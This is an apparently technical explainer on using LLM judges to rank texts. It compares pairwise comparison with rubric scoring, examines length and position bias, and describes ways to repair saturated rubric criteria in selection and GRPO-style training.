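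With length balanced, the model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent document 57.0 per cent of the time. This is close to the rubric's 54.2 per cent, although the rubric figure covers the full dataset and includes any effect of length. Most of comparison's advantage over the rubric may therefore depend on length.

The lawyers weren't necessarily biased. A longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the instruction to write more could have improved the weaker documents. The lawyers were also no more likely to choose the longer document when the difference in length was large, which is some evidence against a simple preference for length. But the study can't show that they detected the six intended qualities independently of length.

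The results by experience are another reason for caution. Lawyers with at least 20 years of practice chose the document from the higher level only 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent for those with three years or less. The groups had seven and three members respectively, so chance could explain much of the difference. Still, if the labels measured quality as senior lawyers understand it, you would expect the more experienced group to choose the higher-level document more often.

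### LLM judges on the same documents

Yang and colleagues gave the same work to eight LLM judges, and each followed the intended order more often when comparing than when scoring. These are the shares of single judgments that matched the intended order for the lawyers and five of the judges, counting ties as half.

| Judge | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
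| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.702 | 0.449 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.820 | 0.533 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.852 | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.465 |

Because the document intended to be better is almost always longer here, the 0.890 for Claude Opus 4.8 could come from careful reading or from a preference for length. Results from the two GPT models suggest that a preference for length is a real possibility. A statistical model given only surface features, such as word count, sentence length and number of headings, predicted GPT-5.4-mini's preferences better than GPT-5.4's (AUROC of 0.75 against 0.57). GPT-5.4-mini, the smaller model, also had the higher win rate.

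GPT-5.4's rubric scores did worse than chance because of the penalties. The average points for merits rose from 9.4 for intermediate documents to 9.9 for good and 10.3 for excellent, but the average deductions also grew, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, which left net scores of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's average scores put excellent above intermediate on 83 per cent of tasks instead of 37. The longer documents may have contained more faults, in which case the deductions were right and the label "excellent" was too generous.

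All six qualities rose and fell together in the original documents, which seldom happens in real ones. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 more pairs of documents that were stronger in some qualities and weaker in others. Pairwise comparison still outperformed scoring, 0.58 to 0.45.

### Ranking student essays

*LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) used pairwise comparisons to produce ordinary essay marks. An LLM judge read two essays with the rubric, wrote its reasoning, and chose the better one or a tie. A small neural network then learned a rating for each essay from 5,000 sampled pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula. A linear conversion gave the lowest-rated essay the bottom mark on the scale and the highest-rated essay the top mark.

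The table shows agreement with human marks on two sets of essays. ASAP is the set of English student essays from Sunkavalli's audit, and TOEFL11 is a set of essays by English learners. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large errors most. The traits column shows results for an existing method that scores each trait separately and combines the scores.

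| Judge | ASAP: direct | ASAP: traits | ASAP: comparison | TOEFL11: direct | TOEFL11: traits | TOEFL11: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

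Comparison beat direct scoring in all ten cases and trait scoring in nine. It also made the choice of judge much less important. On ASAP, the judges' average agreement had a standard deviation of 0.021 with comparison and 0.122 with direct scoring.

It's hard to credit the whole gain to comparison, because two other features of the method could contribute. Stretching the ratings over the full scale corrects much of a judge's severity and compression, which raises kappa even if the order of the essays hasn't improved. The network also computes each rating from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the essay's content, so what it learns about one essay carries over to similar ones. A fairer test of comparison alone would be to train the same network on direct scores, stretch its ratings in the same way and compare the two rankings.

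### Two writing benchmarks that changed method

Lech Mazur's creative writing benchmark originally used absolute marks. Each language model wrote 500 short stories with ten required elements per story, such as a character, an object and a tone. Seven LLM judges answered 16 questions about every story, and the model's score was its average on a scale from 0 to 10. The benchmark now has judges compare two stories written for the same elements and turns the margins into a Thurstone-style rating. Its maintainers want future public rankings to use these ratings, and say absolute marks may still be useful as diagnostics.

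Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, stopped updating its record of the benchmark as a result. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* preserves the leaderboard of 8 August 2025, which covers 50 models, and describes it as the last release with absolute scores. But the benchmark's own archive holds a later set of scores, labelled version 4 and dated April 2026, so absolute scoring seems to have continued after August 2025.

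According to Epoch AI, the new ratings centre on zero and depend on which models are in the pool, so a model's rating can change even if its stories don't. For example, adding a fourth explanation with a strength of 8 to the three explanations of the Moon's phases raises the average, so A's rating falls from 0.69 to 0.35, though A still leads B by the same amount. Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, needs scores between 0 and 1 with a fixed meaning, and these ratings don't provide them.

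EQ-Bench also uses comparisons in its test of emotional intelligence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares responses on eight qualities, such as empathy and depth of insight, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into Elo scores. EQ-Bench's Creative Writing v3, which replaced a version the site now labels "legacy", has Elo scores as well. The benchmark fixes DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 and the small model Ministral 3B at 200, and scales the rest to fit. This keeps the scale's zero and unit stable, but the scores of models in between can still change as new comparisons arrive.

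Neither Epoch's account of the Mazur benchmark nor EQ-Bench's leaderboard says that the switch to pairwise comparison was made because the old scores had hit a ceiling, so the two switches are not in themselves evidence of saturation.

How well comparison works for fiction depends on the judge. *LitBench* tested judges on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with known human preferences. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with people on 73 per cent of pairs, and models trained for the task reached 78 per cent. Either kind of judge is useful when a benchmark can pool many verdicts, but its verdict on a single pair would still often be wrong.

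### The number of comparisons

A set of $N$ texts has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. Eight candidates make 28 pairs, or 56 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while pointwise scoring needs eight calls. A hundred texts make 4,950 pairs, but a developer with that many doesn't need to compare them all. Levtsov and Ustalov cite earlier work showing that the number of comparisons needed for an optimal ranking can grow in proportion to $N \log N$, only a little faster than the number of texts.

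Best-of-N sampling requires only a winner, and a knockout tournament among eight candidates produces one in seven comparisons. Using so few comparisons makes the result fragile, because the best text has to win three in a row and one wrong verdict eliminates it. If the judge correctly prefers it with probability 0.669 in each comparison, it wins the tournament 30 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random pick.

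Scoring all the candidates first and comparing only those tied for the top mark often takes less compute than comparing every pair. If the judge's probabilities for each mark are available, calculating an expected mark takes even less and may separate the tied candidates without any comparisons.

### Order and contradictions

Many judges favour a text because of its position in the prompt, so Shibata and Miyamura showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. With Mistral-7B, the verdicts were inconsistent for 51.4 per cent of pairs, about the rate expected from random choice. Even so, comparison with this judge agreed better with the human marks on ASAP than its direct scores did, so its consistent verdicts must have held some information.

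Judging each pair in both orders stops position from favouring either text, but doesn't recover the information lost to position bias. Suppose that, without this bias, a judge would choose the better of two texts 62 per cent of the time, and that the bias makes it choose the first of two equally good texts 73 per cent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the better text then wins 82 per cent of the time when it comes first and 38 per cent when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, they conflict for 58 per cent of pairs, and 73 per cent of the consistent results favour the better text.

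Verdicts on different pairs can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking fits all three. If the texts are equally good and the judge chooses at random, a quarter of all trios form a cycle. Repeating the comparisons will usually break these cycles, because the win rates approach 50 per cent.

Other cycles persist because the judge weighs different qualities against each other. Suppose three texts rank A > B > C on accuracy, B > C > A on depth and C > A > B on style. A judge that prefers whichever text is ahead on two of the three qualities will always choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same rating, while the winner of a knockout depends on which two are compared first. Comparing on one axis at a time avoids this kind of cycle if the judge keeps to that axis.

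### Ties and lost information

A judge that is allowed to answer "no difference" will still produce ties, which are correct when the texts are equal but slow the ranking down. Suppose the better of two texts wins 67 per cent of the comparisons that have a winner. Without ties, its lead reaches two standard errors after about 31 comparisons. If 80 per cent of comparisons are ties and each tie counts as half a win for each text, this takes about 170 comparisons.

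Levtsov and Ustalov report that Bradley–Terry rankings did poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties and needed many observations to stabilize. But in an experiment with synthetic data based on a text-generation benchmark, the rankings stayed reliable even with many ties.

The meaning of a tie is also unclear. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that public arenas usually treat a comparison of two models like a chess game, so a draw changes both models' ratings. A weaker chess player who draws with a stronger one has shown some skill, but two models may draw on an easy prompt only because almost any model would have answered it well.

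A plain verdict also omits the size of the difference, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5 per cent of some models' outputs. Those models fell to near the bottom on measures based on edit distance, while the ranking from pairwise comparisons hardly changed. A developer who worries about rare, serious failures needs a measure that reflects how bad they are. The Mazur benchmark keeps some of this information because its judges' verdicts include margins.

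Pairwise comparison also can't establish whether a text is good enough. The best of eight explanations may still be too hard for any child to follow, so a pass/fail threshold needs an absolute mark or at least a reference text of known quality in the pool. Yang and colleagues add that a rubric, unlike a bare preference, can show why one document is better. For its writing leaderboard, the data company Surge AI has judges compare two responses blind and also assess eight qualities, including creativity and truthfulness.

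### When comparison only finds style

A ceiling hides small differences in accuracy, but it also hides the influence of style on the accuracy marks. Comparison brings both back. Suppose two answers are equally accurate and one is better in style by a full mark, a quarter of which leaks into the judge's impression of accuracy through the halo effect. With noise of 0.3 marks, the judge will call the more stylish answer more accurate in

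$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.25}{0.3\sqrt{2}}\right) = 72 \text{ per cent}$$

of comparisons. With marks from 1 to 5, both answers might simply have received a 5, and a random choice between them would at least have favoured neither style.

High consistency therefore doesn't prove that comparison has found a difference in accuracy, because the more stylish answer can win in both orders and on every repetition. A prompt that asks only about accuracy may reduce style's influence, but the judges in Feuer and colleagues' study also compared responses criterion by criterion, and their verdicts on different criteria were still correlated.

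Comparison removes the ceiling when the judge can detect a real difference on the axis that the scale concealed. To check for this, a developer can take pairs that tied at the top mark and have the judge choose one text or answer "no difference", showing each pair in both orders. For a sample of the pairs, an editor then rewrites the losing text to match the winner's length and polish without changing its facts or reasoning. If the judge still picks the original winner, the difference probably lies in the substance. If most verdicts flip or become ties, as many of the lawyers' preferences flipped when the lengths were reversed, the judge was choosing largely by style, and picking one of the tied texts at random would be safer.

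## Recalibrating the rubric so that its axes separate texts again

A developer who needs absolute scores, or scores on separate axes, can't replace the rubric with pairwise comparison and has to repair it. The options are to rewrite the top anchor so that fewer texts reach it, add scored example texts, split the saturated axis into narrower ones, or change the weights and retire axes that no longer separate texts.

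### Rewriting the top anchor

To rewrite an anchor, an editor takes a sample of texts that all got a 5, picks out the best and the weakest, and describes what only the best ones do. That description becomes the new requirement for a 5. Suppose 60 per cent of the explanations of the Moon's phases get a 5 for clarity. The editor notices that a child who read one of the best could work out a phase the text never mentions, while the other texts would only let a child repeat what they said.

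| Mark | Old anchor | New anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The child could follow the explanation at first reading and retell it. | As for 4, and the text says where the Sun, Earth and Moon stand and which side of the Moon is lit, so that the child could work out a phase it doesn't describe. |
| 4 | Every step follows from the last, though a sentence or two needs a second reading. | The child could follow the explanation at first reading and retell it. |
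| 3 | The main idea comes across, but a necessary step or term goes unexplained. | The main idea comes across, but the child would have to reread a sentence or would miss a step or term. |

The new scale still has five marks, and the anchors for 1 and 2 are unchanged. It merges the old 3 and 4 into a single 3 and divides the old 5s between 4 and 5. Some weaker explanations now tie, but this matters little in best-of-N selection because they rarely win.

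The new anchor can also be too strict. In the earlier example of a hard ceiling, the best 60 per cent of texts shared the top mark, and an error-free judge choosing from eight candidates gained 0.64 standard deviations of quality. If only the best 20 per cent reach the rewritten 5 and the next 40 per cent get a 4, the gain rises to 1.21, compared with 1.42 for a perfect ranking. The gain stays at about 1.21 if one text in eight gets a 5. If only 2 per cent do, it falls to 0.86, because most groups of eight then contain no 5 and most of the texts that used to share the top mark now share a 4.

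### Whether judges follow detailed anchors

These gains depend on the judge applying the new wording. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) tested how much judges use such instructions. Using eight datasets with human marks on 34 criteria, it gave the judges three prompts: a generic request to rate quality, the same request with the criterion's name, and a full rubric with a definition and an anchor for every mark. The table shows the average correlation between the judges' marks and the human marks.

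| Judge | Generic request | Name of criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the full rubric added little beyond the name of the criterion. It helped the two smallest Llama and Mistral models and made Phi-3 worse. Averaged over the judges, the full rubric raised the correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 on one collection of stories but left it at 0.41 on FLASK, a set of knowledge and problem-solving tasks.

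These models are now old, and correlation is an incomplete test of an anchor. If a stricter definition of a 5 lowered every score by the same amount, the correlation would not change even though the judge had followed the instruction.

In a more direct test, Fan and Yoon (2026, *MetaRubric*) took 1,000 responses to medical questions that had earned credit for a criterion, and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion while leaving general statements in place. A judge that applied the criterion would then give no credit, but GPT-4o-mini still gave it in 82.0 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only general statements, the two judges gave credit in 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of cases, respectively. The required content therefore had some effect, but most of the credit didn't depend on it. Both judges are small models, and larger ones may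 be better at detecting missing content.

In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, the criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives, but the judge gave credit to an answer that only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions. They point out that wording the criterion as "considers the patient's location" invites this mistake, while "asks for the patient's location" doesn't. A rewritten anchor should therefore name something whose presence or absence a reader can check. The new anchor for a 5 on clarity partly does this, since a reader can check whether the text gives the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, but the judge still has to guess what a child could work out.

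*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. A rubric written by an earlier method required the correct maximum area, which leaves the judge to calculate it. The rubric written by the paper's method required an answer of 144 square units.

The deletion test is also a quick check on a rewritten anchor. A developer can remove the passage that earns the 5 from a few dozen texts and count how many still score a 5. If most do, the judge isn't applying the anchor, and the developer needs a different wording or a stronger judge before relying on the new scores.

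### Adding graded example texts

An anchor can describe a 5 without making clear how it differs from a strong 4, but example texts can show the boundary. The developer chooses a weak 5 and a strong 4 whose scores several people agree on, and puts both in the prompt with a sentence explaining each score. The two texts should be similar in length and polish, or the judge may learn to give a 5 to longer texts.

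None of the studies discussed here tested graded examples on a saturated axis. The closest evidence comes from Yamauchi and colleagues, who found that a reference answer, which is an example of a 5, improved agreement with human marks. They measured agreement over the whole scale, so their result doesn't show that examples would separate texts that all score 5.

Examples may work partly by turning scoring into comparison, in which case they would introduce the weaknesses of comparison, including a preference for longer texts. They also make every call more expensive, and they suit a recurring task better than a benchmark in which every prompt is different.

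A developer can check whether the judge uses the marks on the examples by swapping them, so that the weaker text gets the 5. If the scores of new texts hardly change, the judge is ignoring the marks, and the examples cost money without moving the boundary.

### How saturated criteria stop group-based training

The research on splitting and reweighting comes mostly from reinforcement learning, where a saturated criterion does more damage than in a single selection. GRPO, the training method introduced earlier, compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the mean reward $\bar r$ of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

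$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes the response more or less likely. If all eight responses meet a criterion with weight $w$, the criterion adds the same amount to every $r_i$ and to $\bar r$, so it cancels. *RuACT* (2026) points out that this holds for any $w$, so raising the weight of a saturated criterion can't restore its signal.

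Dividing by the standard deviation lets small differences count as much as large ones. If seven responses score 0.90 and one scores 0.91, the highest-scoring response has an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, ignoring $\epsilon$. Its advantage would be the same if the seven had scored 0.50 and it had scored 1.00. The gap of 0.01 may be only noise in the judge's scores.

Saturated criteria are common in such training. *RuACT* trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and found that all eight responses met the criterion in 35.7 per cent of 122,768 observations, and all eight failed it in another 25.2 per cent. Yazdani and colleagues found that 52 to 81 per cent of criteria gave every response in a group the same verdict, depending on the dataset and model.

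Chen and colleagues looked at the total score instead of single criteria. In 24.5 per cent of 32,653 groups, all eight responses got the same score, so the model learned nothing from the group. The shared score was at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5 per cent of these collapsed groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that groups almost always collapse because every response meets the rubric's criteria.

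However, every response scored at least 0.8 in 75.4 per cent of all groups, collapsed or not. From these figures, about 31 per cent of the high-scoring groups collapsed, compared with 4 to 5 per cent of the others, so collapse is linked to high scores. It is less certain that the high-scoring responses met every criterion. The judge, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, read the rubric and gave one overall score. A lenient judge would produce the same pattern, and a response can score 0.8 with a criterion unmet.

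When a group's scores vary little, their method checks whether the responses are nearly identical in wording and meaning. If they are, the program leaves the group out of training, because no rubric could separate them. If the responses differ, it treats the rubric as the cause and saves the best- and worst-scoring responses as a pair. When high-scoring groups with little variation become common enough, the program pauses response training and uses the saved pairs to train the same model to write better rubrics.

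The resulting model averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for a method that switched between the two kinds of training on a fixed schedule. When the researchers kept the rubric training but put the low-variation groups back into response training, the average fell to 70.8. Groups with identical scores have zero advantages anyway, so the drop suggests that near-ties do harm, though it doesn't measure how much the division amplifies noise. The new rubrics also didn't eliminate saturation, since the share of collapsed groups was 24.2 per cent near the start of training and 22.4 per cent at the end.

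### Splitting a saturated criterion

Responses that all pass a criterion can still differ in how well they meet it. The *RuACT* researchers had an independent judge rate such responses on a scale from 0 to 1, and its ratings varied in 71 per cent of the saturated cases. *RuACT* tries to recover these differences by replacing part of the saturated parent criterion with narrower child criteria:

1. The model in training writes eight responses, and the judge marks each one as passing or failing every criterion.
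2. For up to three criteria that all eight pass, another language model proposes up to five children each. It sees the question and the parent but not the responses.
3. The judge applies the proposed children to the same eight responses.
4. The program keeps a child only if at least one response passes it and at least one fails. If too few children qualify, the proposing model gets one more attempt, with feedback on the rejected ones.
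5. The parent and at most three surviving children share the parent's weight.

If the parent has weight $w$ and $m$ children survive, response $i$ earns

$$w\left[(1-\lambda)\,e_i + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} e_{ik}\right],$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if the response passes the parent and 0 otherwise, $e_{ik}$ is the same for child $k$, and $\lambda$ is the share of the weight that goes to the children. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5. A parent worth 6 points with three children then keeps 3 points, and each child gets 1. Without this sharing, three new criteria at full weight would make the topic count four times as much as its author intended.

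One of their cases is a question about the muscles used in breathing out. All eight responses explained that the abdominal muscles contract and raise the pressure in the abdomen. The three child criteria covered the external oblique, the internal oblique and the transversus abdominis. Two responses passed all three and kept the parent criterion's full weight. Two passed all but the external oblique and kept five-sixths of it. The other four passed none and kept half.

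The verdicts in this case don't look reliable. One response stated that the transversus abdominis "contracts to increase abdominal pressure" and helps push the diaphragm up, and it passed the child on that muscle. Two others used the same words about pressure, added that this helps expel air, and failed. The child was about raising pressure, so all three should have received the same verdict, unless some other part of the responses made the difference. The program can't detect such errors, because an inconsistent verdict makes a child look useful.

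Most of the narrower criteria failed to separate the responses, as had the criteria they were split from. Of 93,523 candidates, 64 per cent produced the same verdict for all eight responses, and the program kept 21 per cent. During training, the share that all responses passed rose from 43 to 54 per cent. As a model improves, more of the narrower criteria also stop separating its responses, so the developer has to repeat the splitting.

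For a fixed rubric, a developer can apply the same rule by hand, using a few dozen texts instead of the eight responses. The developer might split clarity into two axes, one for whether terms are explained before their first use and one for whether steps are in a logical order. *Chasing the Tail* (2026) addresses the same range of quality, and Fan and Yoon describe it as improving how well a rubric separates responses that are all good.

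### Reweighting and retiring axes

Reweighting leaves the criteria alone and increases the influence of those that still separate responses. The *RuACT* researchers tested a version that multiplies a criterion's weight by

$$1 + 2p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of the group's responses that meet the criterion. A criterion that half of them meet gets 1.5 times its weight, while a saturated one keeps its weight and still contributes nothing. The table compares the average scores on two medical and two scientific benchmarks after training with each method.

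| Rubric during training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0 | 56.5 |
| Reweighted | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| Split when saturated | 47.0 | 57.3 |
| Split, with extra help on criteria that all responses fail | 47.2 | 59.1 |

Splitting did better than reweighting with the smaller model but no better with the larger one. A second judge scored splitting higher with both models, by 1.9 and 0.8 points. The researchers trained each model with a single random seed, so gaps of a point or less may be due to chance. The method in the last row also shows the unmet criteria to a frozen copy of the model and trains the model to imitate that copy's word choices. This extra help accounts for much of the gain at 4 billion parameters, so the full method's result doesn't mainly reflect how it handles saturated criteria.

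A pass rate near one half doesn't show that a criterion measures quality. A judge that tossed a coin would also pass half the responses, and the formula would give that criterion the largest boost. The model from educational testing that Yazdani and colleagues use, mentioned earlier, keeps the two apart. It is the two-parameter model of item response theory, and they call their method Rubric Response Theory. The probability that response $i$ meets criterion $j$ is

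$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the response's overall quality and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. The discrimination $a_j$ determines how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. A coin toss has a discrimination near zero, whatever its pass rate.

With a discrimination of 1, a response of average quality ($z = 0$) passes a criterion of difficulty −2 in 98 per cent of cases and one of difficulty 1 in 16 per cent. If its quality rises to 1, the chances become 99.9 and 50 per cent, so only the harder criterion reveals the improvement. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which for this model is

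$$I_j = a_j^2\,\frac{\varphi(u)^2}{\Phi(u)\,\big(1-\Phi(u)\big)}, \qquad u = a_j(z_i - b_j),$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. A criterion carries 44 times as much information about a response at its own difficulty as about one three units above it, if its discrimination is 1. A saturated criterion is one whose difficulty lies far below the quality of all the responses.

The method predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text and updates the predictions during training. It then estimates a response's most probable quality given its passes and failures, assuming that quality is normally distributed around zero, and uses this estimate as the reward. For the two criteria above and a standard deviation of 1 for quality, a response that passes only the easy one gets a quality of −0.16, while a response that passes only the hard one gets −0.31. An ordinary total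 with equal points for both criteria would give these responses the same score. Two responses with the same verdict on every criterion still tie under the method.

Yazdani and colleagues sorted the criteria in a medical and a scientific dataset by how often the untrained model failed them, making four difficulty bands per dataset. In seven of the eight bands, including all those of medium difficulty or above, the model met 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points more of the criteria with their method than with ordinary GRPO. Across four datasets, the gain was 1.7 points when training Qwen3.5-4B but −0.2 and 0.1 points when training two other models, so the overall benefit may be specific to Qwen3.5-4B. Each condition had only one training run.

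Estimating discrimination added little to this result. When the researchers used the model to predict a response's verdict on one criterion from its other verdicts, the pooled AUROC was 79.5 per cent with estimated discriminations and 79.4 per cent with all of them fixed at 1. Most of the benefit of the item response model therefore came from its difficulty parameters.

Information can also guide which criteria to retire. Yazdani and colleagues had the program judge one criterion at a time, re-estimate the quality of the eight responses, and pick the unjudged criterion that was most informative about them. Training with half the criteria came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all of them. But compared with their own method on the full rubric, it lost about 1.2 points, and picking half the criteria at random lost 1.6.

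A developer with a fixed rubric can drop a fully saturated axis without changing any ranking, but should first confirm on several batches of texts that it stays saturated. Dropping the axis removes protection against a future text that fails it.

### Separating texts on something unimportant

Any of these repairs can make scores differ without making them more accurate. *RuACT* tested this on 300 new groups of responses. It compared the rubric's ranking with an independent judge's ratings, counting tied rewards as half right, and included a control with shuffled child criteria.

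| Criteria | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Parents only | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With matched children | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| With shuffled children | 90.4% | 53.6% |

The shuffled children separated the most pairs but ordered them worst. Random tie-breaking alone would have left agreement unchanged, so the shuffled children must also have reversed some pairs that the parents had ordered correctly. The matched children raised the share of separated pairs by 23 points but raised agreement by only 3 points, and agreement was measured against another language model.

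Chen and colleagues' rubric training has a related weakness. It rewards a new rubric for widening the gap between two saved responses while keeping them in the order set by the old scores. If the old rubric scored them 0.86 and 0.84, a new one that gives them 0.90 and 0.60 earns the maximum reward, even if the gap of 0.02 was noise and the second response is better. Only about 5 per cent of the pairs they analysed had a gap below 0.025, which limits the problem, but the gap between the highest and lowest of eight noisy scores will often exaggerate a real difference.

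On RewardBench 2, an outside test of whether a judge picks the better response, their rubrics averaged 49.2 per cent, compared with 46.0 for the fixed-schedule method. Safety was the only one of the six categories in which they did worse, with 41.6 per cent against 43.5, and a developer who cares most about safety would miss that loss by looking only at the average.

High discrimination in an item response model doesn't prove that a criterion measures well either. Discrimination measures how closely a criterion follows the quality that the other criteria share. If most criteria reward completeness, a criterion for brevity may get a low discrimination even if it measures brevity well. Yazdani and colleagues accept that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need more than one kind of quality.

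The blind human comparison described earlier avoids this circularity. Before a new axis affects any decision, raters can compare pairs of texts that tied on the old axis but score differently on the new one, and say whether the difference matters. The developer keeps the axis only if the raters tend to agree with its order and think the difference matters. The pairs have to come from texts that weren't used to choose the axis, because an axis chosen for separating one set of texts will look better on that set than on others.

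### Thresholds for required properties

A rubric should keep a required property such as safety even when every text has it, but the property works better as a threshold than as a ranking axis. The developer can reject every text that scores below, say, 4 for safety and rank the rest on the other axes.

A threshold also prevents high scores on other axes from making up for a failure. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.2 and depth 0.3. An answer that scores 2 on safety loses 0.6 points compared with one that scores 5, but scoring two marks higher on depth cancels the loss. With a safety threshold, the unsafe answer is rejected regardless of its depth. If no candidate passes, the program has to generate more or return nothing, whereas simply picking the highest total would always return one of the existing candidates.

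In group-based training, a requirement that all eight responses meet provides no training signal, but it takes effect as soon as one response fails it. If the other rewards are equal, that response gets an advantage of −2.65. *RuACT* keeps this protection because it checks for saturation separately in each group. When one response fails the parent criterion, that criterion is no longer saturated and regains its full weight.

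Other methods protect requirements less directly. Fan and Yoon shift weight toward groups of criteria that the model often fails, but they sort criteria into four classes (nice to have, should have, must have, and things the answer must not do) and keep the weights in that order. If the starting weights were 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, a weight could at most double or halve. Rubric Response Theory has no such safeguard, since its reward doesn't use the points that the rubric's author assigned. A safety criterion that nearly every response passes can count for little until a response fails it, and how much the failure counts depends on the estimated parameters.

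A threshold doesn't correct the judge's errors. In Fan and Yoon's deletion test, judges gave credit for missing content in most cases, and they would pass the same texts under a threshold. Wrongful failures accumulate across criteria. If a judge wrongly fails 2 per cent of good texts on each of ten required criteria, and the errors are independent, 18 per cent of good texts fail at least one. A developer could measure both kinds of error before setting the cut-off by testing the judge on texts with planted faults and texts known to be sound.

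### Scores from different dates

Scores from the old and new rubrics don't mean the same thing. An explanation that got a 5 for clarity in March may get a 4 in October because the anchor changed. This problem arises constantly during training, because the criteria can differ from one group to the next. *RuACT* warns that reward sizes can't be compared between runs with different scoring rules, so a rising reward curve may reflect changes in the rubric as much as improvement in the model. Quality estimates from Rubric Response Theory are also specific to each rubric, since the method assumes that they average zero for each one.

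One solution is to use separate rubrics for guiding selection and measuring progress. *RuACT* changed its criteria during training but evaluated every finished model with the same original rubrics. A developer can likewise revise the working rubric and report scores from a frozen copy with a fixed judge and prompt, though the frozen copy will eventually saturate too.

After revising a rubric, the developer can score a stored set of texts with both versions. If their average for clarity falls from 4.6 to 3.8, a new model that averages 4.0 on the new rubric probably writes more clearly than one that averaged 4.6 on the old. Subtracting 0.8 doesn't convert the score of a single text, because texts that used to get a 5 now get either a 4 or a 5. The developer has to rescore the text to find its new score.
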